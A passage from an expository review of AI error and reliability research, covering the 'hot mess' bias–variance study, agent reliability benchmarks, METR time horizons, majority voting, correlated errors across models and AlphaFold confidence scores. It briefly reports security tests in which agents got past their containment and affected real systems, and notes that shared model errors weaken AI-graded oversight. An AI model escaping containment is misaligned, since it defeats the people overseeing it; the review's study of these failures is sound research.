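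Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million makes random errors 10,000 times rarer but only about doubles the distance to the nearest error. Users who encounter only random noise would be much safer, but someone searching for an error would still find one very close to the original image.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, but neural networks have curved ones, so Ford and colleagues tested it on several image classifiers. For each test image, they measured the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and had a program search for the nearest error. Most of the distances it found were close to the formula's prediction. The search may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be smaller.

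For an individual image, the distance to the nearest error can differ greatly from the prediction. A classifier labeled 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when noise with σ = 0.08 was added. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found a poodle error at 0.189. But it also found an error with a different label at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

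The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given error rate, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is largest when the boundary is flat.

However, the theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the original image. Suppose the boundary were a sphere around the original with a radius of just under 390σ. About 1% of noisy copies would fall outside it. A typical copy would be less than 2σ from an error, but the original would be almost 390σ from one. So only the measurements support the claim that errors lie close to original images.

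Ford and colleagues found exceptions among models trained on adversarial examples. Such training can protect a model against one kind of change but make it more vulnerable to another. One model that reads handwritten digits resisted small deliberate changes better than an ordinary model, but was less accurate in Gaussian noise, at 78% compared with 97%. For a similar model for photographs, the nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicts. That model was also less accurate than an ordinary one on pictures with severely altered contrast, at 55% compared with 86%.

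The invisible predictive features mentioned earlier would explain why particular changes to an image cause errors. The geometry explains only how close to the image an error is likely to be, given how often noise causes errors. Both accounts could therefore be true.

The distances in the formula are changes in pixel values, which can be very small. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the formula doesn't give a distance for prompts to a language model.

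## Do more capable models make fewer random errors?

More capable models generally make fewer errors, but the remaining errors are not always easier to predict. On hard questions and long tasks, a larger share of a more capable model's errors can differ from one run to the next.

### Errors after long reasoning

Hägele and colleagues measured how error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, changes as models reason longer and get larger. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, exam questions from MMLU, and 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench, in which a model must fix a reported problem in real software.

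For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers to each question came from ten sets of worked examples, each used three times. In a check with larger samples, averages over all questions stabilized by about 30 answers per question, although figures for a single question may not.

The team grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning, and also on SWE-bench tasks that took more actions. The researchers also asked the models about subjects such as being shut down. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run, though the researchers chose this example for its unusually high variance.

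Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the 30 answers to each question into a half with longer reasoning and a half with shorter reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a run that has gone wrong may also take longer.

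Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that the extra room helps models notice and correct mistakes, but the companies don't publish how their budgets work. A larger budget is therefore not a warning sign in the way that unusually long reasoning on a particular question is.

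### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To study the effect of model size, the team grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy rose fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Two other families of open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, mostly showed the same pattern, but Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

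Error-incoherence is only a share, so it can rise even as the total error falls. If a model answers a question correctly in a share p of its runs, the 1-or-0 scoring used earlier for Systems A and B gives:

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

total error = 1 − p

Dividing the variance by the total error gives p, so error-incoherence on a single question equals the success rate. As a model improves on that question, it becomes more incoherent by this measure until it makes no errors. For a group of 100 questions, the result depends on how the remaining errors are distributed across the questions.

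| Questions | Model | Results | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Smaller | Each right in 10% of runs | 90% | 0.1 |
| Hard | Larger | Each right in 60% of runs | 40% | 0.6 |
| Easy | Smaller | Each right in 70% of runs | 30% | 0.7 |
| Easy | Larger | 95 always right, 5 always wrong | 5% | 0 |

The larger model in this example makes fewer errors on both kinds of question. Its error-incoherence rises on the hard questions because it now sometimes gets them right, and falls on the easy ones because only a few fixed mistakes remain. The same process could produce both trends in the Qwen3 results. Hägele and colleagues used a different formula for MMLU, but they report similar trends with squared error.

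Mistakes in the answer key could also lower error-incoherence on easy questions. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time appears to make the same mistake every time, which counts entirely as bias. As larger models make fewer real errors, these false ones make up more of the total. Hägele and colleagues assumed that the keys contained no mistakes.

In another experiment, researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. However, the networks always chose the most likely token, so the variance came from different starting points instead of repeated runs. The experiment shows that a network can learn the goal sooner than it learns to follow a long path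 accurately.

### What the results imply about future failures

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They acknowledge that they did not investigate why longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors, and that their measure of bias needs a known right answer, which many open-ended tasks lack. They also worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a capable model on a badly specified goal. They did the research in summer 2025, so the results don't cover 2026 models.

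Critics mostly object to this forecast. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the experiments could not justify conclusions about future AI systems' goals, whatever the results. He also says the paper blurs its technical definition of "incoherence" with the everyday meaning. Another post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the paper's single measure groups together failures that have different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion.

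These objections to the forecast are persuasive. An agent could pursue the same wrong goal by a different route on each run, and if its results varied, the measure would count some of that difference as variance. Some agent failures in 2026 did look purposeful. In security tests cited in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, for example, agents got past their containment and affected real systems. But the measured trends don't depend on the forecast, and they show that greater accuracy does not by itself make the remaining errors consistent.

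### Reliability of agents from 2024 to 2026

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent handles simulated airline customers, for example by changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions.

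| Dimension | What its metrics record | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, types of action, order of actions and cost | Outcomes often differed; types of action varied less than their order |
| Robustness (3) | How well accuracy holds up under technical faults, changed data formats and paraphrased instructions | Mostly high for faults and formats, mixed for paraphrases |
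| Predictability (3) | Calibration, discrimination and a score that combines them | Calibration improved; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (2) | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | The newest models broke fewer rules; serious violations were rare |

The metric for outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of:

(2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or in none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An earlier preprint stated this calculation incorrectly, and the version published at the ICML conference in 2026 corrects it.

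Measuring consistency over only five runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on a task should score 0 for consistency, but it can't succeed in exactly half of five runs. Its average score over many such tasks would be 0.2.

The researchers averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They kept safety separate because an average could hide rare but severe harm. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more limited set of actions makes consistent behaviour easier.

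Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. One explanation in the paper is that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. Another possible explanation, based on the formula, is that a weak model that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent, and becomes less consistent when it starts to succeed occasionally. Low consistency can therefore be a sign of progress, although it still makes an agent hard to rely on.

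The researchers address the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that accurate. Their evidence is limited because they ran each benchmark with only one set of software around the models and used a language model to judge safety violations.

### How errors add up over a long task

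Majumdar's calculation for tokens also applies to the steps of an agent's task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a one-half chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With 99.9% accuracy, it would complete 100 steps about 90% of the time, and its chance would not fall to one half until 693 steps. This improvement would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it would let the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

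*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) makes the same argument about small gains per step. It also reports that models make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, so accuracy per step can drop as a task goes on. Letting models reason before answering reduced this effect.

As with tokens, repairs make success more likely than the formula predicts. A shared cause of failure does too, because the formula assumes that steps fail independently. If two steps each work 90% of the time and always fail together, the chance that both work is 90%, not the 81% the formula predicts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and concludes that multiplying their separate reliabilities is invalid.

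### A constant chance of failure per minute

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 80%.

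Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. This chance is called the hazard rate, and a constant one works like radioactive decay. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

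success = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon = T × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it.

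For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much less well. METR's *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gives its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, but the model predicts 93. Its 50% horizon was almost five times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but its 80% horizon was less than twice as long. The improvement was therefore much smaller for users who needed an agent to succeed four times out of five.

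The mismatch is uncertain because METR had few long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon, quoted in *How to game the METR plot*, runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the lower end, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also describes a mistake in the original fitting method, which raised strong models' 50% horizons and generally lowered 80% horizons. Correcting it in March 2026 cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Even with a full 20% cut, the predicted 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be about 74 minutes.

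### Does the chance of failure fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the hazard rate change over time. It can be written as:

success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's model, in which the hazard rate is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first part is less likely to fail in the next minute. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord that his constant rate was probably wrong, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

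The value of k makes a large difference for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon, as the formula shows.

| Length of task | Success with k = 1 | Success with k = 0.6 | Success with k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the 50% horizon | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.2% |
| One tenth of it | 93.3% | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times as long | 0.1% | 6.3% | 19.7% |

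For two agents with the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones. With k = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, and k would have to be about 0.48 to match METR's figure of 27 minutes. But Hamilton's estimate of k for this model was similar to those for other models. Ord was puzzled by this and suggested the data for any single model may be too noisy.

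Hamilton found that larger, more capable models had lower hazard rates at every stage of a task. He found no link between a model's size and k, however, so larger models' hazard rates didn't fall faster during a task. He suggests that people are better than models at correcting their errors as they go. He also warns that the estimates rest on limited data, especially for weak early models.

A low k can also arise without any error correction. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in each hour, and half are easy, with a 10% chance. The agent fails 30% of one-hour tasks overall. If it failed at a constant 30% per hour, it would complete 17% of five-hour tasks. Instead it completes 31%, the average of 3% for hard tasks and 59% for easy ones. The combined hazard rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each kind of task. Ord noted in his first paper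 that mixing tasks, or people of different ability, could have this effect. The gap between people and AI agents is therefore only suggestive evidence that people recover from mistakes better.

Another possibility is that longer tasks are harder as a whole, not just longer. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, similar to a chess player's rating. An agent then "plays" against the task, and the gap between their ratings determines its chance of winning. This fits the data about as well as a constant hazard rate and leads to a curve like the one METR uses:

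success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

Here β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton compared his formula with METR's on 14 language models, and each formula fit seven of them better. But according to Ord, the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time is one twentieth as long under Hamilton's formula as under METR's. Many useful jobs need at least 99% reliability, and the data aren't enough to determine how long a task agents can complete at that level.

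### Failures on very easy tasks

Random errors distorted METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy for it. When METR replaced all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

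This happens because a steep curve gives almost no probability to a failure on a very easy task. A few such failures therefore make the whole fitted curve flatter, which lowers it for short tasks and raises it for long ones. METR tried an alternative that caps the chance of success at 99.5%, so that failures on easy tasks change the rest of the curve less. Across reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

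The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that a single person's time is within a factor of three of a task's true length in 80% of cases. When nobody completed a task, a researcher estimated its length, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four. This noise flattens the curve further. One rough correction would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR considers these figures very uncertain. Measurement error may therefore explain part of the gap between Ord's prediction and the measured 80% horizon.

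METR also tested which curves best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best curves had the same steepness for every model and differed only in the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. The data therefore don't clearly show that any particular model is unusually unreliable on short tasks for its overall ability, or that the two horizons are proportionally closer in newer models.

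### Mistakes in the answer keys

Measuring very low error rates requires very large tests. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, researchers would need about 3,000 successes in a row. METR's collection has about 230 tasks. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing his formula from METR's would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 very easy tasks.

Adding more questions to a test doesn't help if the answer key contains errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 20 of them. Even a perfect model would have a measured error rate of 2%. A model that answers 1% of questions wrongly would make about 10 errors on the other 980 questions and lose marks for about 20 correct answers, so its measured rate would be about 3%. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% would have a measured rate of 2.1%, which is less than a third lower, although it makes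 only a tenth as many errors.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) argue that mistakes like these hide the failures that remain in strong models. Developers may assume that a model's last few errors are faults in the test and stop looking at them. Someone has to check each disputed answer by hand to find out whether the model or the test is wrong.

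Other researchers had found faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so the team behind the agent study based its main results on the other 26. Accuracy was much higher on these tasks than on the full set, and calibration was also better. An agent that says it is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident if the answer key marks it wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, so faulty keys don't explain why agents succeed on one run and fail on the next.

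## Can repetition, voting and checking remove the errors?

Repetition can remove errors that differ from run to run, but not errors that the runs share. Adding other models helps less than users might expect, because different models often give the same wrong answer. Checks that don't depend on a model can catch shared errors, though each kind covers only part of what a user needs to know.

### Majority votes with independent errors

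Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question wrongly on each run, independent of its other runs. A user asks five times and takes the majority answer. At least three of the five runs are wrong with a probability of:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

With 11 runs this falls to about 1.2%, and with 21 runs to about 0.1%.

The vote fails at most this often, because three wrong runs may give three different wrong answers. The right answer then wins with only two votes. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) calculates the effect for a question with M possible answers when errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. If a model is right with probability p, the right answer's share of the votes in a contest with any one wrong answer is:

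p(M − 1) / (pM − 2p + 1)

With four options and an accuracy of 40%, this share is 67%. A vote over enough runs would therefore almost always select the right answer, even though most runs are wrong. If all the wrong runs gave the same answer instead, a majority vote over five runs would be wrong 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single run.

When outputs are numbers, users can average several runs, which is called ensembling. Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on the science questions of GPQA. They took 320 samples per question, each with a probability for every answer option, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. For each group size, they compared ten groups that shared no samples. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of samples in a group, and bias did not change. In the earlier example with a bias² of 4 and a variance of 2, averaging 32 runs would reduce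 the total error from 6 to about 4.06.

### When errors are correlated

The variance falls this fast only if the errors are independent. Correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two outputs tend to err together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Suppose E outputs each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is Eσ² plus E(E − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by E² gives:

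variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/E)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the average of five outputs has 44% of the variance of a single output, and the average of 32 has 32%. No number of outputs brings it below 30%. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the same formula to the share of correct votes. Averaging E correlated outputs reduces the variance as much as averaging E/(1 + (E − 1)ρ) independent ones. That number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 when ρ = 0.3.

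Hägele and colleagues measured variance separately for each question, so they didn't run into this limit. Repeated runs of one model on one question are independent, and whatever they have in common counts as bias. Correlation appears across many questions because the runs tend to fail on the same ones.

A limit on the variance doesn't always limit how accurate a vote can become. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as voters are added, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the probability that a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If the shared cause is the question itself, that probability is the share of questions that a single run usually gets wrong. The table shows three models with an average accuracy of 80% on questions with two possible answers.

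| How often a run is right | Errors, one run | Errors, majority of five | Errors, very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 20% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 100% on half the questions, 60% on the rest | 20% | 15.9% | 0% |
| 90% on four fifths of the questions, 40% on the rest | 20% | 14.3% | 20% |

ρ is 0.25 in both uneven cases, but very many votes remove all the errors only in the case where runs are right at least 60% of the time on every question. In the other case, where a fifth of the questions have a success rate of 40%, voting corrects the occasional errors on the easier questions but makes the answers to the harder ones wrong every time, so the error rate returns to 20%. A user who knows only the average accuracy can't tell which of these cases applies.

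### Do different models make different mistakes?

Voting between models from different companies would help more if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this using models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. In the HELM collection, which covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a Hugging Face collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

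Models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. But random choice is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. Faulty answer keys may also explain part of the agreement, since accurate models are marked wrong when they give the same true answer and the key is incorrect.

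Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are, correcting for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so plain agreement is a poor measure of whether models make similar mistakes. The paper's measure removes the agreement expected by chance and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

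Developers have since replaced many of these models, but newer work also finds shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors on 1,000 items was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

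Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and a third of the items came from those that people disagreed on most. Some shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But correlation is also high on other tasks. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 among five models that classified software packages, making the five equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations.

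In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. The weaker models' votes probably account for part of that gap, and a user can choose the best model only after testing them all. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the group "knows" the answers. That inference is weak because, if each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

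Shared errors also make the common practice of having one model grade another less reliable. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself, and so overrates models less accurate than it is. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

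### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when the right answer to each step is clearly the most likely one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, an experiment at Cognizant AI Lab using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

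The researchers used a new call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, for every move. The prompt contained the rules, a method for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. A program repeated each call until one reply had three more votes than any other, then passed the winning position on to the next call.

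The chance that the wrong reply wins can be calculated for the worst case, in which all wrong replies are the same. Suppose a reply is right with probability p and the winner must lead by k votes. For every sequence of votes that the wrong reply wins, there is a mirror-image sequence that the right reply wins. The winner has k more votes than the loser, so the mirror-image sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. It follows that:

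chance that the right reply wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of around one in 1,000 for replies of normal length. At exactly that rate, the formula gives the following results.

| Required lead k | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | about 35% |
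| 3 | about 1 in a billion | about 99.9% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes errors about 1,000 times rarer, so the required lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

The formula assumes that every step is about equally easy, but a few were harder. On one step, the program needed 18 votes to reach a decision. The disks were listed from bottom to top, and the wrong replies treated the first disk listed, number 14, as the top one, so they moved disk 13 onto a peg that already had disk 2 on top. The right reply was still the most likely, so it eventually won. If the misreading had been more likely, extra votes would only have made the wrong move more certain to win.

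To reduce such repeated errors, the program discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong. The discarded replies were rare, so removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The result comes from one run by a company's own laboratory, on a puzzle that a short conventional program solves perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say their aim was to test whether a model can carry out a known method over very many steps. The experiment is convincing for that purpose, but the model didn't have to find the method.

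### Why voting gains less on undivided tasks

The computation needed for voting rises quickly as each call covers more steps. If each step is right with probability p, all m steps in a call are right with probability p^m, so the program must sample many more replies before enough of them match. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the total computation for a given lead is proportional to 1/p^(m − 1). At 99% accuracy per step, putting 100 steps in each call takes about 2.7 times as much computation as one step per call, and putting 1,000 in each call takes about 23,000 times as much.

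Many tasks also produce replies that a program can't compare. Two runs that choose the same move produce identical text, but two good summaries of an article may have no sentence in common. A second model could judge whether the summaries agree, but it would make errors of its own. Even when the steps are small, voting on each one doesn't show whether the overall plan is right.

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step on this problem, using multiplication as the test. The model proposed how to divide each calculation, and further calls to the model voted on the divisions, the partial results and the way to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. Unlike most research tasks, these problems still have exact answers and divide naturally into parts.

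Even when an action can't be undone, an agent can vote on proposed actions before taking one, as the Hanoi system did. Voting helps if proposals are only occasionally bad, but not if most proposals contain the same mistake.

### Checks that don't depend on the model

Checking each output can find a right answer even when it isn't the most common one. If a model is right 20% of the time and a perfect check can recognise right answers, the probability that ten independent attempts include at least one right answer is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. At that accuracy, a majority vote on a two-option question would almost always fail.

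*Formal proof* comes closest to a perfect check. Someone writes a mathematical statement in a formal language, and a model writes a proof in the same language. A proof checker, such as Lean, then checks whether every step follows from the rules. How far this check can be trusted depends only on the checker and the assumptions in the statement, not on how the model found the proof or how many attempts failed.

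The checker can't confirm that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a programmer wants a proof that a program sorts lists, and writes only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the original items. Contradictory assumptions also let a false conclusion pass the checker, because any conclusion follows from them. A person who understands the problem must therefore still read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

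*Executable tests* run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They catch many plausible-looking errors, but they don't check other inputs. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028, but fails for 2100. *DIANOIA* (2026) classes running the tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, as complete verification, meaning that the results determine whether an answer is good. This is true only if a good answer is defined as one that passes those tests.

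Gaps in the tests matter more when the model is rarely right. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones, and a user keeps the first program that passes. If 20% of the model's programs are correct, the probability that the user keeps a correct one is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.04), or 83%. If only 1% are correct, this falls to 17%. More attempts don't improve either figure, because each one gives an incorrect program another chance to pass.

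*Retrieval of the source* means finding the document that a claim depends on and comparing the claim with it. This exposes invented references and misquotations, even when every model makes the same mistake. But a real source can be wrong, and a search may miss other sources that contradict it. The reader also has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, because a matching title doesn't show that it does.

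Asking several models whether a claim is true is a poor substitute for checking the source. *JuryProbe* (2026) tested panels of models that judged claims, some of which the researchers had corrupted, without reference texts. In the two main tests, the correlation between the models' failures to notice false claims was 0.37 and 0.40. The panels agreed that a false claim was true about 3 and 18 times as often as they would have if the models' errors were independent.

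### Abstaining when confidence is low

When no outside check is available, a system can withhold answers that are likely to be wrong and leave those questions to a person. To identify them, it can use a probability that the model gives, agreement between runs, or a score like those AlphaFold attaches to its predicted protein structures. Whichever measure it uses must be well calibrated and also good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

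*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures discrimination by pairing every task an agent succeeded on with every task it failed. The score is the share of pairs in which the agent had higher confidence on the successful task. A perfect score is 1, and random confidence values would give 0.5. Discrimination improved in newer agents on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

Kohli's figures show how many correct answers would be lost if a system abstained whenever the models disagreed. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of these answers were right. Combining this with the panel's overall accuracy gives the following breakdown.

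| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models agreed | 290 | 29 |
| The models disagreed | 430 | 251 |

A panel that answered only when all nine models agreed would avoid 90% of its errors but withhold 60% of its right answers. Unanimity has a discrimination score of about 0.65 if ties count as half. People would have to deal with the 681 items the panel left unanswered, and about one in eleven of the answers it did give would be wrong. Kohli calculates that unanimous answers would be right 99.99% of the time if the models' errors were independent.

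Agreement between runs of one model has the same weakness. In the SimpleQA experiment, about one in eight of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro still gave under the consistency check were wrong.

Abstaining has the least downside when the system can try again. In the Hanoi experiment, the program could discard overlong replies, even though about nine in ten were right, because replacing one took only another call to an inexpensive model. A researcher who sets aside an uncertain answer, however, usually has to find the right one by other means.

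## What errors do scientific prediction models make?

Many scientists use models built for a single task, such as predicting a protein's shape or next week's weather. Because researchers can compare these predictions with measurements, they can often tell what kind of error a model makes. Several errors that look random in a single output are systematic.

### AlphaFold and its confidence score

A protein is a chain of linked amino acids, called residues. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of residues. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules.

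Each AlphaFold 3 prediction comes with a confidence score called pLDDT, which rates every part of the structure from 0 to 100. It estimates another score, LDDT, which compares the distances between nearby atoms in the prediction with those in the experimental structure. During training, a program generates complete structures and calculates their accuracy. A separate part of the network, the confidence head, learns to predict this accuracy from the network's internal representation of the protein. It can then estimate the accuracy of a new protein's predicted structure without an experimental one.

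*Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (Rathkopf, 2025) describes pLDDT as the agreement between several sampled structures, although a footnote correctly describes it as the output of a trained head. A trained head can give a low score to a mistake that recurs in every sample, which agreement between samples would not reveal. But the head also makes errors of its own and can give a high score to a wrong structure.

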